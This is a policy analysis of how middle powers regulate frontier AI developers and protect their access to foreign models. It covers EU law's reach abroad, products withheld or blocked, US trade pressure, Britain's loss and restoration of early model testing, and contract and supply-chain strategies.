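The researchers recorded who owed each duty, whether it was legally binding and what followed a breach. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence" so that readers would not mistake a gap in the law for incomplete research. An AI model helped find and code many provisions, but a researcher checked each entry against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

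Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. (The study's conclusion gives fifteen, probably because Germany reaches three only if EU law is counted.) But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Evaluation is the clearest example. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on it, of which six are binding and 90 let organisations assess themselves. They conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on developers. That may be slightly too strong, since they count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as such a duty in their detailed results. The finding on incident reporting is firmer. No jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding rule in force that requires developers to report serious incidents.

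Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute does some of the most advanced testing in the world, but it relies on companies choosing to submit their models.

Most bans also concern use. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 cover what people do with AI and only 24 cover what a system can do. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but it usually has to wait for a forbidden use to happen.

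The numbers do not represent all middle powers, because the sample was chosen deliberately. The researchers excluded defence and national security, and they partly based their categories on the EU Act, which makes the EU look more complete. They also counted legal texts, and practice can differ. An interviewee in Japan, which has no binding provisions, said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

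### Do EU rules apply everywhere in practice?

Countries that do not regulate developers themselves might still benefit from European rules. The "Brussels effect" is the idea that the EU, by regulating its own large market, ends up setting rules for the world. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the term to a 2012 paper by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. People use the term in several ways. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes EU law that directly covers foreign companies, foreign legislatures that copy EU law, and companies that follow EU rules elsewhere without being legally required to.

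The EU AI Act covers foreign companies, but other countries have had less success copying it. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose duties on developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's bill, which borrows heavily from the Act, to go further in its present form. Foreign legislators who borrow from the Act mostly take its rules for high-risk uses. Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study that ties a duty to a property of the model itself.

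*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) compares the idea that the EU AI Act sets a world standard with the more modest idea that it is one approach among several and countries learn from each other. The record on legislation so far fits the more modest idea better.

Another disagreement is about whether companies that follow AI rules in one market would also follow them elsewhere. Christoph (2026), whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks they have less reason to do so than they did with data protection. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data. Having paid for that, they had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full risk assessments to European customers and only the legal minimum to others. Keeping two levels of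 paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

Schwab and colleagues contrast Christoph's view with an earlier argument by Iradukunda (2025). Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model, not the product around it, and that making a separate model for each market would cost so much that signatories will in effect follow the Code everywhere. The two views are closer on frontier models, because Christoph accepts that the EU could shape practice if it specifies its requirements early enough to affect how developers build them.

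Kenya probably benefits from some of the duties the EU places on AI developers but not others. If a developer tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, the results apply to the same model sold in Nairobi and Paris. Protecting the weights against theft makes everyone safer, and safety training usually stays with the model wherever it is sold. But the developer can share its documentation, incident reports and answers to regulators only within Europe, and an API supplier can set some filters differently for each country. EU rules might therefore make the model Kenya gets safer without giving Kenya the information to judge how safe it is.

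It is also hard to tell how much of this safety work is due to EU rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Developers also have their own reasons to test for the worst risks. An American company that runs the same tests in every market may be following EU rules, Californian law or its own policy.

### How much hold does regulation have on frontier developers?

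In the January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that foreign regulation will do little to change how companies develop frontier models. He accepts that such laws formally only set conditions for entering a market. But if a developer cannot afford to leave the market or build a separate model for it, those conditions in effect regulate development, and he expects the US government to resist them.

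He argues that the EU was able to shape technology worldwide while few politicians were following the issue. Officials negotiated the details, companies built their procedures around them, and the rules were hard to undo by the time opposition formed. Heads of government now follow AI, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. If a European rule became very burdensome, a developer could ask the US administration for help, and the EU would risk retaliation.

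Leicht also thinks that by trying to regulate models built abroad, middle powers would use up their limited influence over Washington on safety benefits for the whole world, when they urgently need to protect their own economies. He thinks they should focus on how people use AI at home, defences against misuse and a national strategy for a world in which others build the models.

He concedes that his criticisms of the AI Act apply least to its GPAI rules, and he calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective way to implement them. But he doubts that Europe gains enough information beyond what SB 53 provides to justify the effort.

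One answer to him is that most middle powers already do what he recommends. Schwab and colleagues find that the great majority of existing provisions concern how people and organisations buy, use and spread AI, so his objection to regulating developers applies mainly to the EU, South Korea and a few bills that have not passed.

Since he wrote, Europe has also begun to use its powers against the largest American developers, and OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules despite American resistance to international ones (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). And the AI Office can get information that SB 53 does not give to foreigners. Anyone can read a safety framework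 that a company publishes in California, but a foreign regulator cannot use Californian law to ask follow-up questions or examine the model.

These answers show that regulation can get information out of frontier developers. They do not refute Leicht's main prediction, which concerns demands that would cost a developer serious money or cause serious delay, because answering a questionnaire takes little money or time. No one has yet seen what happens if the Commission orders a leading American company to withdraw or retrain a model. The White House's request in September to review American models before Britain tests them suggests that Washington would intervene.

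Leicht's case is even stronger for a country with a smaller market than the EU's. Such a country can regulate its own hospitals, banks and ministries, and it can try to use some of Europe's influence over developers. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on Iradukunda, suggest that the country could keep a database of serious incidents, using the same categories of harm as the Code, and share it with the AI Office, which has the power to question the developer. The cost would be modest, but the AI Office would decide which incidents to pursue, and the country would depend on Brussels as well as on the developer.

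## Does regulating AI cost a country access to it?

Governments that want to regulate AI often hear that suppliers will stay away if they do. A country's rules could affect its access in four ways:

- A supplier withholds or delays a product because complying would be expensive, or because it cannot tell what the rules require.
- A regulator blocks the product.
- A frontier state retaliates through trade, for example with tariffs or limits on chip exports.
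- Developers come to trust a country's regulators or testers, and let them have models earlier.

Different people make the decision in each case, so evidence about one case is of little use for understanding the others. An American phone maker that delays a feature in Europe has different reasons from a White House official who wants to see a model before the British do.

### Products that suppliers withheld or regulators blocked

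The table lists ten of the better-documented cases since 2023. In the first six the supplier held the product back, and in the last four a regulator intervened.

| Product and place | What happened | Law or reason cited | Did it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, EU | Google left the EU out of a 180-country launch in May 2023 | Privacy | Yes, after two months |
| Meta AI assistant, EU | Meta postponed the launch in June 2024 | Privacy | Yes, after nine months, with fewer functions |
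| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, EU | Apple announced a delay in June 2024 and launched in the US that October | Competition | Yes, five months after the US |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, EU | Meta's licences of September 2024 and April 2025 excluded EU companies and residents | "Unpredictable" regulation, reportedly privacy | No, except inside other companies' products |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, EU and Britain | OpenAI left both out of its launch in December 2024 | No specific law | Yes, after less than three months |
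| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods, EU | Apple left the EU out of its launch in September 2025 | Competition | Yes, after three months |
| ChatGPT, Italy | The privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023 | Privacy | Yes, after four weeks |
| DeepSeek app, Italy | The privacy regulator issued a similar order in January 2025 | Privacy | The order had no end date, but the weights stayed downloadable |
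| DeepSeek app, South Korea | DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's advice | Privacy | Yes, after ten weeks |
| Grok chatbot, Indonesia and Malaysia | Both governments blocked it in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes | Online content | Yes, within about three weeks |

Privacy law was the main issue in six of the ten cases, and competition law in two. No case was clearly about a law written for AI. However, eight began before August 2025, when the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so the Act had little chance to cause any. Worry about future rules may also have influenced some companies. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several open-weight models without giving a reason, and AI law could be part of the reason.

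Companies' explanations for withholding AI from a market should be treated with some caution. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the real difficulty was complying with the GDPR when training on Europeans' data. Yet Meta planned to release the models in Britain, which has almost the same privacy law, because it found British regulators easier to predict. If that was the reason, uncertainty deterred Meta more than the strictness of the law did, and a regulator can reduce uncertainty without weakening any protection.

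Apple blamed its delay in releasing Apple Intelligence in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open some of their products' functions to rivals. Apple said the law could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that Apple was using AI to hold back competitors. When Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in 2025, the same software update added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Many Europeans would therefore have waited about as long for a version in their own language even without the law.

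Most blocks by regulators ended after the supplier made fairly modest changes. OpenAI got ChatGPT back into Italy by explaining its use of data more clearly, letting people object to that use, and asking users their age. DeepSeek instead told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italian companies could still run DeepSeek's downloadable models on their own machines despite the block, so blocking an app cuts off ordinary users much more thoroughly than businesses with engineers.

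These cases cannot show how often regulation causes a country to lose access to AI, because hardly anyone counts the launches that go ahead. Ten delays out of twenty launches would be far more worrying than ten out of a thousand. One launch that went ahead was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general sale on 1 September 2026 with a watermark in its output that the EU AI Act requires, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Lists of lost products don't usually include launches like this.

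A proper estimate would also need a comparison with lightly regulated countries, where companies delay products too, because of language, payment systems or a shortage of computing power. But the list could understate the effect of regulation, since companies don't announce products they decide never to offer in Europe.

### American trade pressure

The US government has openly threatened countries over their digital rules, and some of its threats concern AI hardware. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that proposed tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. The accompanying White House fact sheet singled out the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that kept such taxes or rules with additional tariffs and with export restrictions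 on American technology and chips, which are needed to run even open-weight models.

That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what it called discrimination against American companies. It named nine possible targets, including Mistral.

American officials have objected to AI rules too, though less forcefully. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Neither objection included a stated threat to withhold AI.

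Several governments have made concessions, mostly on taxes and platform rules:

- Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.
- The EU agreed in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", while insisting that its digital laws were not part of the deal.
- South Korea promised in November 2025 that its platform rules would not discriminate against American companies.

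Britain's experience shows that trade disputes can disrupt cooperation on AI even with a country that has no general AI law. In September 2025 Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States that included cooperation on AI. The US suspended the agreement in December, and press reports put this down to frustration with Britain over other matters, including its digital services tax and food standards.

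It is hard to tell how much American pressure has weakened AI rules themselves. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, and European companies had also lobbied for the delay. In these disputes, the US government never withheld a model from a country because of its AI law. Leicht's prediction about costly demands on developers remains untested.

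### How Britain lost early access to models and got it back

Britain is the best case for judging whether skill at testing AI models earns a country better access to them. The government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to measure what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. AISI has more than a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by Britain's AI minister. It depends on developers' goodwill for early access to models.

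The arrangement was unreliable at first. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee worried in 2024 about reports that the institute could not get some models before release, despite developers' promises at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. By November 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, British and American government testers were jointly examining an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch.

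The institute evaluated Claude Mythos in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced it. The technology secretary said in ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many other countries then wanted to learn from the British testers. The EU, which has a much bigger market and binding rules, waited about two months for Mythos. This fits the idea that developers give access to testers who are useful to them. But Britain also has a close intelligence partnership with the United States, and had started testing before almost anyone else.

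Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. As with the June pair, the two differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anybody could buy Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organisations. Drawing on a Financial Times report, Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) said that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. The institute did test Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, that same week.

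On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, Kelly (2026) called the request the institute's second blow in a month.

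A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the rule applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither reason concerned British regulation. The official's account is a little hard to reconcile with Britain's access to Astra. Either American agencies had finished with Astra before the British got it, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

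On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting the administration, according to Reuters' account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had not yet received a response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the Telegraph's explanation that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. According to the same account, the restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as the other two. If so, a London-based laboratory had needed the US government's approval to show its models to the British government.

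Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer. The institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

Lobbying may not have been the only cause. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw signs that his resistance to binding safety requirements was weakening. Britain's reputation for testing probably helped Narayan make his case, but it had not prevented the interruption. Shamir had listed Britain's concentration of testing expertise as one thing that could give American allies some leverage, but the US government was evidently willing to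 go without British testing for at least a few weeks.

The British government was also preparing tougher rules when access returned. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Telegraph expected him to announce stricter duties on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. These plans did not stop the White House from changing its mind, but they would mainly affect organisations in Britain, so American developers had little reason to complain.

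### Would a legal right to test have helped?

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for more legal powers over AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and halt their deployment. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee testing before release, but acknowledges that most leading developers are beyond Britain's legal reach.

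A testing law would give Britain more leverage over a developer that preferred not to cooperate, but it would help much less when the developer's own government objected. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there, so Anthropic could have withheld it without breaking such a law. If the White House asked a developer not to submit a model it planned to sell in Britain, the developer would probably delay the British launch. Britain would then lose the product as well as the early test, unless it waived the requirement.

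Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute depended less on early access. They want it to help British testing companies grow and to research problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the British institute's free software for evaluating models. Such work would give other governments more reasons to work with Britain, but it cannot replace testing a dangerous model before it is released, so Britain has good reason to pursue both.

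### Which rules put access at risk

The documented delays mostly come from rules that restrict the data a company can use or make it open its products to competitors. Complying with these rules can require expensive engineering, and companies take even longer when they can't tell what a regulator will accept. Rules that require documentation, safety tests or labels on AI output seem to put access at much less risk, since a developer can usually meet them without redesigning the model. But there are only a few years of evidence on those rules, and companies might react very differently to a duty to retrain a model or postpone its launch.

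Trade retaliation seems most likely when a rule takes money from large American companies, as digital taxes and competition fines do. Rules for domestic hospitals, banks and ministries carry the least risk, because foreign developers and their governments rarely have much reason to object to them.

Europe's experience may not apply to small countries. Most suppliers eventually launched their products in the EU because they wanted its roughly 450 million consumers, and a country of five million is a much less attractive market. Such a country can reduce the risk of losing access by requiring only what a larger market already requires. Anthropic has already built a watermark for the EU, for example, so another country that required the same one would add little to the company's costs.

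Decisions made in Washington, not the importing countries' rules, caused the most serious losses of access in 2026. The June cut-off covered strict and permissive countries alike, and Britain lost early access to American models in September although it had no law regulating frontier developers. Both decisions concerned the most capable models, whose hacking abilities worried American officials. A country that scraps its AI rules might get some consumer features a few months sooner, but it would still be exposed to decisions like these.

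## How can a country make its access to foreign AI more secure?

Even if a country scraps its AI rules, its foreign supplier may still raise prices, limit supply or cut off access. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, treats these as separate risks, comparing the exporter to a software company that keeps raising its prices, to OPEC, which can hold back oil, and to Russia, which stopped most of its gas deliveries to Europe in 2022. He advises governments to be clear about which risk they want to reduce, because a cheap remedy for high prices may not protect against a cut-off, and a country does not need an expensive independent system just to avoid high prices.

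The table compares five common measures.

| Measure | Rising prices | Rationing | Complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps a lot | Helps if they use different data centres | Helps if the order covers only one of them, or if they are under different governments |
| Software that can switch models | Helps a lot, given a second supplier | Helps if another supplier has capacity to spare | Helps if there is still a model to switch to |
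| Inference capacity at home | Helps little if it can run only one company's models | Helps a lot | Helps if the country has a model it can keep running |
| Closed model in a secure government data centre | Helps little | Helps the services that use it | Buys time |
| Fallback model | Gives the buyer a credible threat to leave | Can take over routine work | Keeps essential services going, at lower quality |

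Price rises are the easiest to deal with. A supplier can overcharge customers who can't easily leave, so a country should make it easy to switch. Leicht suggests using independent "scaffolding", the software between a model and its users that fetches records, sends requests and checks answers. A ministry that controls this software can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. It also needs test cases from its own work to check a replacement, because two models may respond quite differently to the same instructions.

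Leicht notes that importers would do better with general-purpose chips, but developers may prefer to export chips they designed themselves, which would tie importers to those developers for longer.

Rationing is harder to prevent. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, but an AI supplier needs chips to answer every request, and it could use the same chips for a large training run or for customers at home. A country cannot stockpile AI as it can oil. Leicht also warns that an exporter can always blame a cut in supply on a shortage that the contract does not cover. He recommends buying inference from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and the importing country itself. But a worldwide shortage of chips would affect all of them, and then only capacity that the country controls would help much.

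Even domestic computing capacity depends on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which Brookings says will leave it exposed to US jurisdiction. A US rule from November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). If Washington refused further licences, a country's installed chips would keep working, but the country could not easily add to or replace them. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy advanced chips jointly and keep a reserve.

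Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option", because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business abroad. The June 2026 order suggests that the prospect of such damage does not always deter a government. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance led many foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and he expects a similar reaction now. He counts some 46 countries already putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

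No country can remove this risk entirely. Leicht thinks that running a whole economy on domestic models and chips would bankrupt a middle power long before any emergency. He would instead use secure data centres and suitable contracts to protect the most sensitive government work, and keep a developer such as Mistral in business as a shared fallback for European allies. A second American supplier would have been enough in June, when the order covered two models from one company, but it would not help against an order covering all advanced American models.

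### Agreements with developers

Some governments have started dealing directly with developers. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and raise money for start-ups. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre programme. OpenAI said it would coordinate these deals with the US government.

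The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and several other companies planned a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it got at home, and to tighten its rules against passing on American technology. This is a compute-for-access deal, in which a country provides land, power or money in return for advanced computing.

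But hosting a data centre does not entitle a country to use it. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. A host therefore needs to negotiate a share of the capacity for its own use, preferably with the right to run other companies' models on it.

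Leicht thinks most Stargate deals are too narrow because they do not aim to supply a whole economy. He proposes framework agreements between a government and the major developers. The government would negotiate its own supply directly and also agree guarantees and conditions for developers' contracts with private companies in the country. A small hospital group or manufacturer could then get protections it could not get alone. However, such an agreement binds only the developer, which must still obey its home government.

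### Agreements with the US government

The Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain signed with the United States in September 2025, covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. Leicht thought much of the deal pointed "in exactly the right direction", and regretted that it then stalled.

The deal was a memorandum without legal force, and its terms tied it to progress on a wider trade agreement. The US government was therefore able to suspend it that December, reportedly over digital taxes and food standards, without breaking any obligation. A government that wants reliable access should try to keep that access separate from trade disputes, although Washington has an interest in linking the two.

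The American AI Exports Program approaches the matter from the seller's side. Groups of companies offer "full-stack" packages, which cover hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and the US government promotes the ones it selects to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the main terms:

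- At least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware should normally be American.
- Americans must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model.
- An open-weight model with a foreign owner can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
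- In exceptional cases a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" may supply the main hardware or the models, but only in its own country.

The last of these terms could help a country that has its own developer. A French package, for example, could in principle use Mistral's models with American chips. The rule on open weights may matter to more countries, because a buyer could ask for a package built around a model it can keep if relations worsen.

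The programme's main weakness for a buyer is that it promises little. A selected package may get government advocacy, help with finance and faster review of export licences, but the call for proposals states that selection does not guarantee a licence. Selection also gives foreign customers no right to continued supply. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

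Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 of them. By then it had renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. From 30 November companies could also submit proposals for specific opportunities abroad, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). It is too early to know whether the programme will give buyers better terms.

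Pax Silica, the US-led pact on AI supply chains, covers minerals, semiconductors, energy, computing and models. According to Brookings, the pact has 24 signatories and can help them withstand Chinese pressure. The State Department official Jacob Helberg has promised joint tenders for ports, railways and highways, and has said that the United States would resist the reach of foreign "burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. In August the department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, PYMNTS reported in *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

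Membership of Pax Silica does not protect a country from losing access to models. Japan and South Korea joined before the EU, yet the June order covered their citizens too. The EU joined in late June, after initial opposition from France. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the White House was restricting Europeans' access to frontier models at the time.

Outlook Business' *China or US* describes the pact as non-binding. But after Kazakhstan alarmed Washington by also joining a rival Chinese organisation, the State Department drafted a letter against joining rival initiatives. The draft, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, describes signing the pact as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". If the department sends the letter, members would have to give up some freedom to work with others without gaining any enforceable right to American AI.

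### The access tier discussed at the G7

The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed at their June summit in Évian, France, would have dealt with access more directly. According to three diplomatic sources cited by Reuters, the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of partners from the American ban (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*). One source said that delegates had raised the idea with US representatives, mainly Commerce Secretary Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Another said that the partners could be countries or companies. The Financial Times first reported the scheme.

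The G7 summit did not adopt it. The leaders discussed principles for access to AI but made no joint declaration on access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). In a joint statement, they promised closer coordination on AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

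At a lunch with the G7 leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. That meeting produced nothing binding either (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Even a declaration would have been only a political promise, because the G7 has no formal powers (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

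President Macron said after the summit that he expected progress on access within weeks. But a month later, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the scheme only as a reported initiative. Lutnick's list of "trusted partners", issued nine days after the summit, contained only American organisations. A real access tier for allies would need published criteria for joining and some limit on when Washington could remove a member, and the US government has published neither.

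### Bargaining power

If formal agreements bind so weakly, a country's access depends more on what the frontier state would lose by cutting it off. Several middle powers supply things the American AI industry needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment. Other countries have minerals or cheap electricity. Norway's hydropower attracted plans for one of OpenAI's Stargate data centres in 2025.

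These positions are easy to misjudge because a company can be based in one country and operate in another. The *AI supply chain country report* by Liu and Turobov (2026), from the University of Cambridge, divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. For each country, it records which elements come from companies headquartered there and which companies, of any nationality, produce or operate there. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of the recorded activities takes place on Swiss territory. In Vietnam, one element is linked to the country's own companies and four to activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing.

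The two governments therefore have different powers. Vietnam can inspect a chip-testing plant, tax it or delay its permits, but a foreign owner may decide which customers the plant serves and whether to move it. Switzerland can regulate a company's head office but may have little control over its factories abroad. Liu and Turobov stress that hosting a headquarters or a factory doesn't prove that a government controls the activity.

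Governments may also overlook some of their strengths. Liu and Turobov analysed 117 policy documents and found that a third of the 137 elements they looked for never appeared. About a third of the references to specific elements concerned just four: public investment, standards, data hosting and national datasets.

Leicht wants middle powers to use their positions in the supply chain aggressively and to negotiate together. Brookings warns against using these positions to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It would rather make it more visible how much each side depends on the other, so that both have a reason for restraint.

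Brookings seems right about open threats, partly because they would work too slowly. If the Netherlands stopped delivering lithography machines, American developers might not run short of chips for a year or more, whereas Anthropic switched off its models within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. The Dutch government would also hurt one of the country's most valuable companies. Washington partly controls the same machines, because some American export rules apply to chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

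Leicht's advice works better in negotiations that are already under way. A country approving a new data centre can ask for reserved capacity before it grants the permits and grid connection, when the developer most needs its agreement. Countries that supply chipmaking equipment and materials could together ask for clearer rules on access to models. A country with no such inputs has much less to offer, although it might join its neighbours to buy inference in larger quantities.

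### A contract for public services

Suppose a country of ten million people wants AI to help 50,000 public employees answer letters, check benefit claims and translate documents. Each employee sends 40 requests per working day, and each request uses 5,000 tokens, counting the question and the answer. The government needs 10 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of €3 per million tokens, it would pay €30,000 a day, or €7.5 million for 250 working days.

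That is tiny compared with the employees' salaries, so the government can afford to pay extra for a more secure supply. Even a 50 per cent surcharge would cost less than €4 million a year. The government might ask for the following clauses.

| Risk | What the contract could require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rising prices | A price cap for three years, and a right to leave at six months' notice with all data and instructions | The supplier retires the model and charges more for the next one |
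| Rationing | Reserved capacity in named data centres in two countries, with penalties for falling short | In a severe shortage, the supplier finds it cheaper to pay the penalties |
| The supplier decides to end the service | Twelve months' notice, during which a copy in a government data centre keeps running | The supplier goes bankrupt or breaks the contract |
| The supplier's government orders a cut-off | A warning if the law allows one, a refund, and a duty to apply for any licence that would restore service | The service stops anyway |

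No contract clause can remove the risk that the supplier's government will forbid it to provide the model. A company will not break the law at home to keep a promise to a foreign customer, and suppliers usually insist on a clause that excuses them in that case. The buyer might get its money back after a lawsuit, but its employees would have no model in the meantime.

The copy in the government data centre could help for a while. If it works without contacting the supplier, nobody can switch it off remotely, although it would get no updates and the right to use it could expire. The government would have to settle these terms before signing, since many suppliers will want a licence that expires unless they regularly renew it.

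The government would also need an open-weight model running on machines it controls, with enough capacity for the work that cannot wait. If a third of the requests are essential, the machines must handle about 3.3 billion tokens a day. The government should send some real work to this model every week and occasionally switch a whole office to it. Otherwise it may discover during an emergency that the benefits software works only with the foreign model.

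### Does alignment with Washington make dependence worse?

Most of these instruments bring a country closer to the United States, and critics worry that this gives Washington more ways to pressure it. A country that buys American chips, models and cloud services under a single agreement will find it harder each year to leave, as its employees learn the products and its software comes to depend on them. Leicht acknowledges concerns that the US government uses technology deals to win concessions in other areas of foreign policy. Brookings adds that middle powers would be left following Washington's priorities if they avoided every independent project for fear of seeming anti-American.

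One reply is that these countries will depend on foreign AI even if they stay out of Pax Silica. Their governments will probably still buy Nvidia's chips, and their citizens will still use ChatGPT. Leicht thinks the United States should remain their preferred partner, and that they should limit the risks through contracts and a choice of suppliers. He also argues that the United States has an interest in offering acceptable terms, because countries that do not trust its supply may spend on domestic models instead. Brookings suggests that countries work within Pax Silica where interests coincide and build separate capacity alongside it, especially in models, data and portable cloud services.

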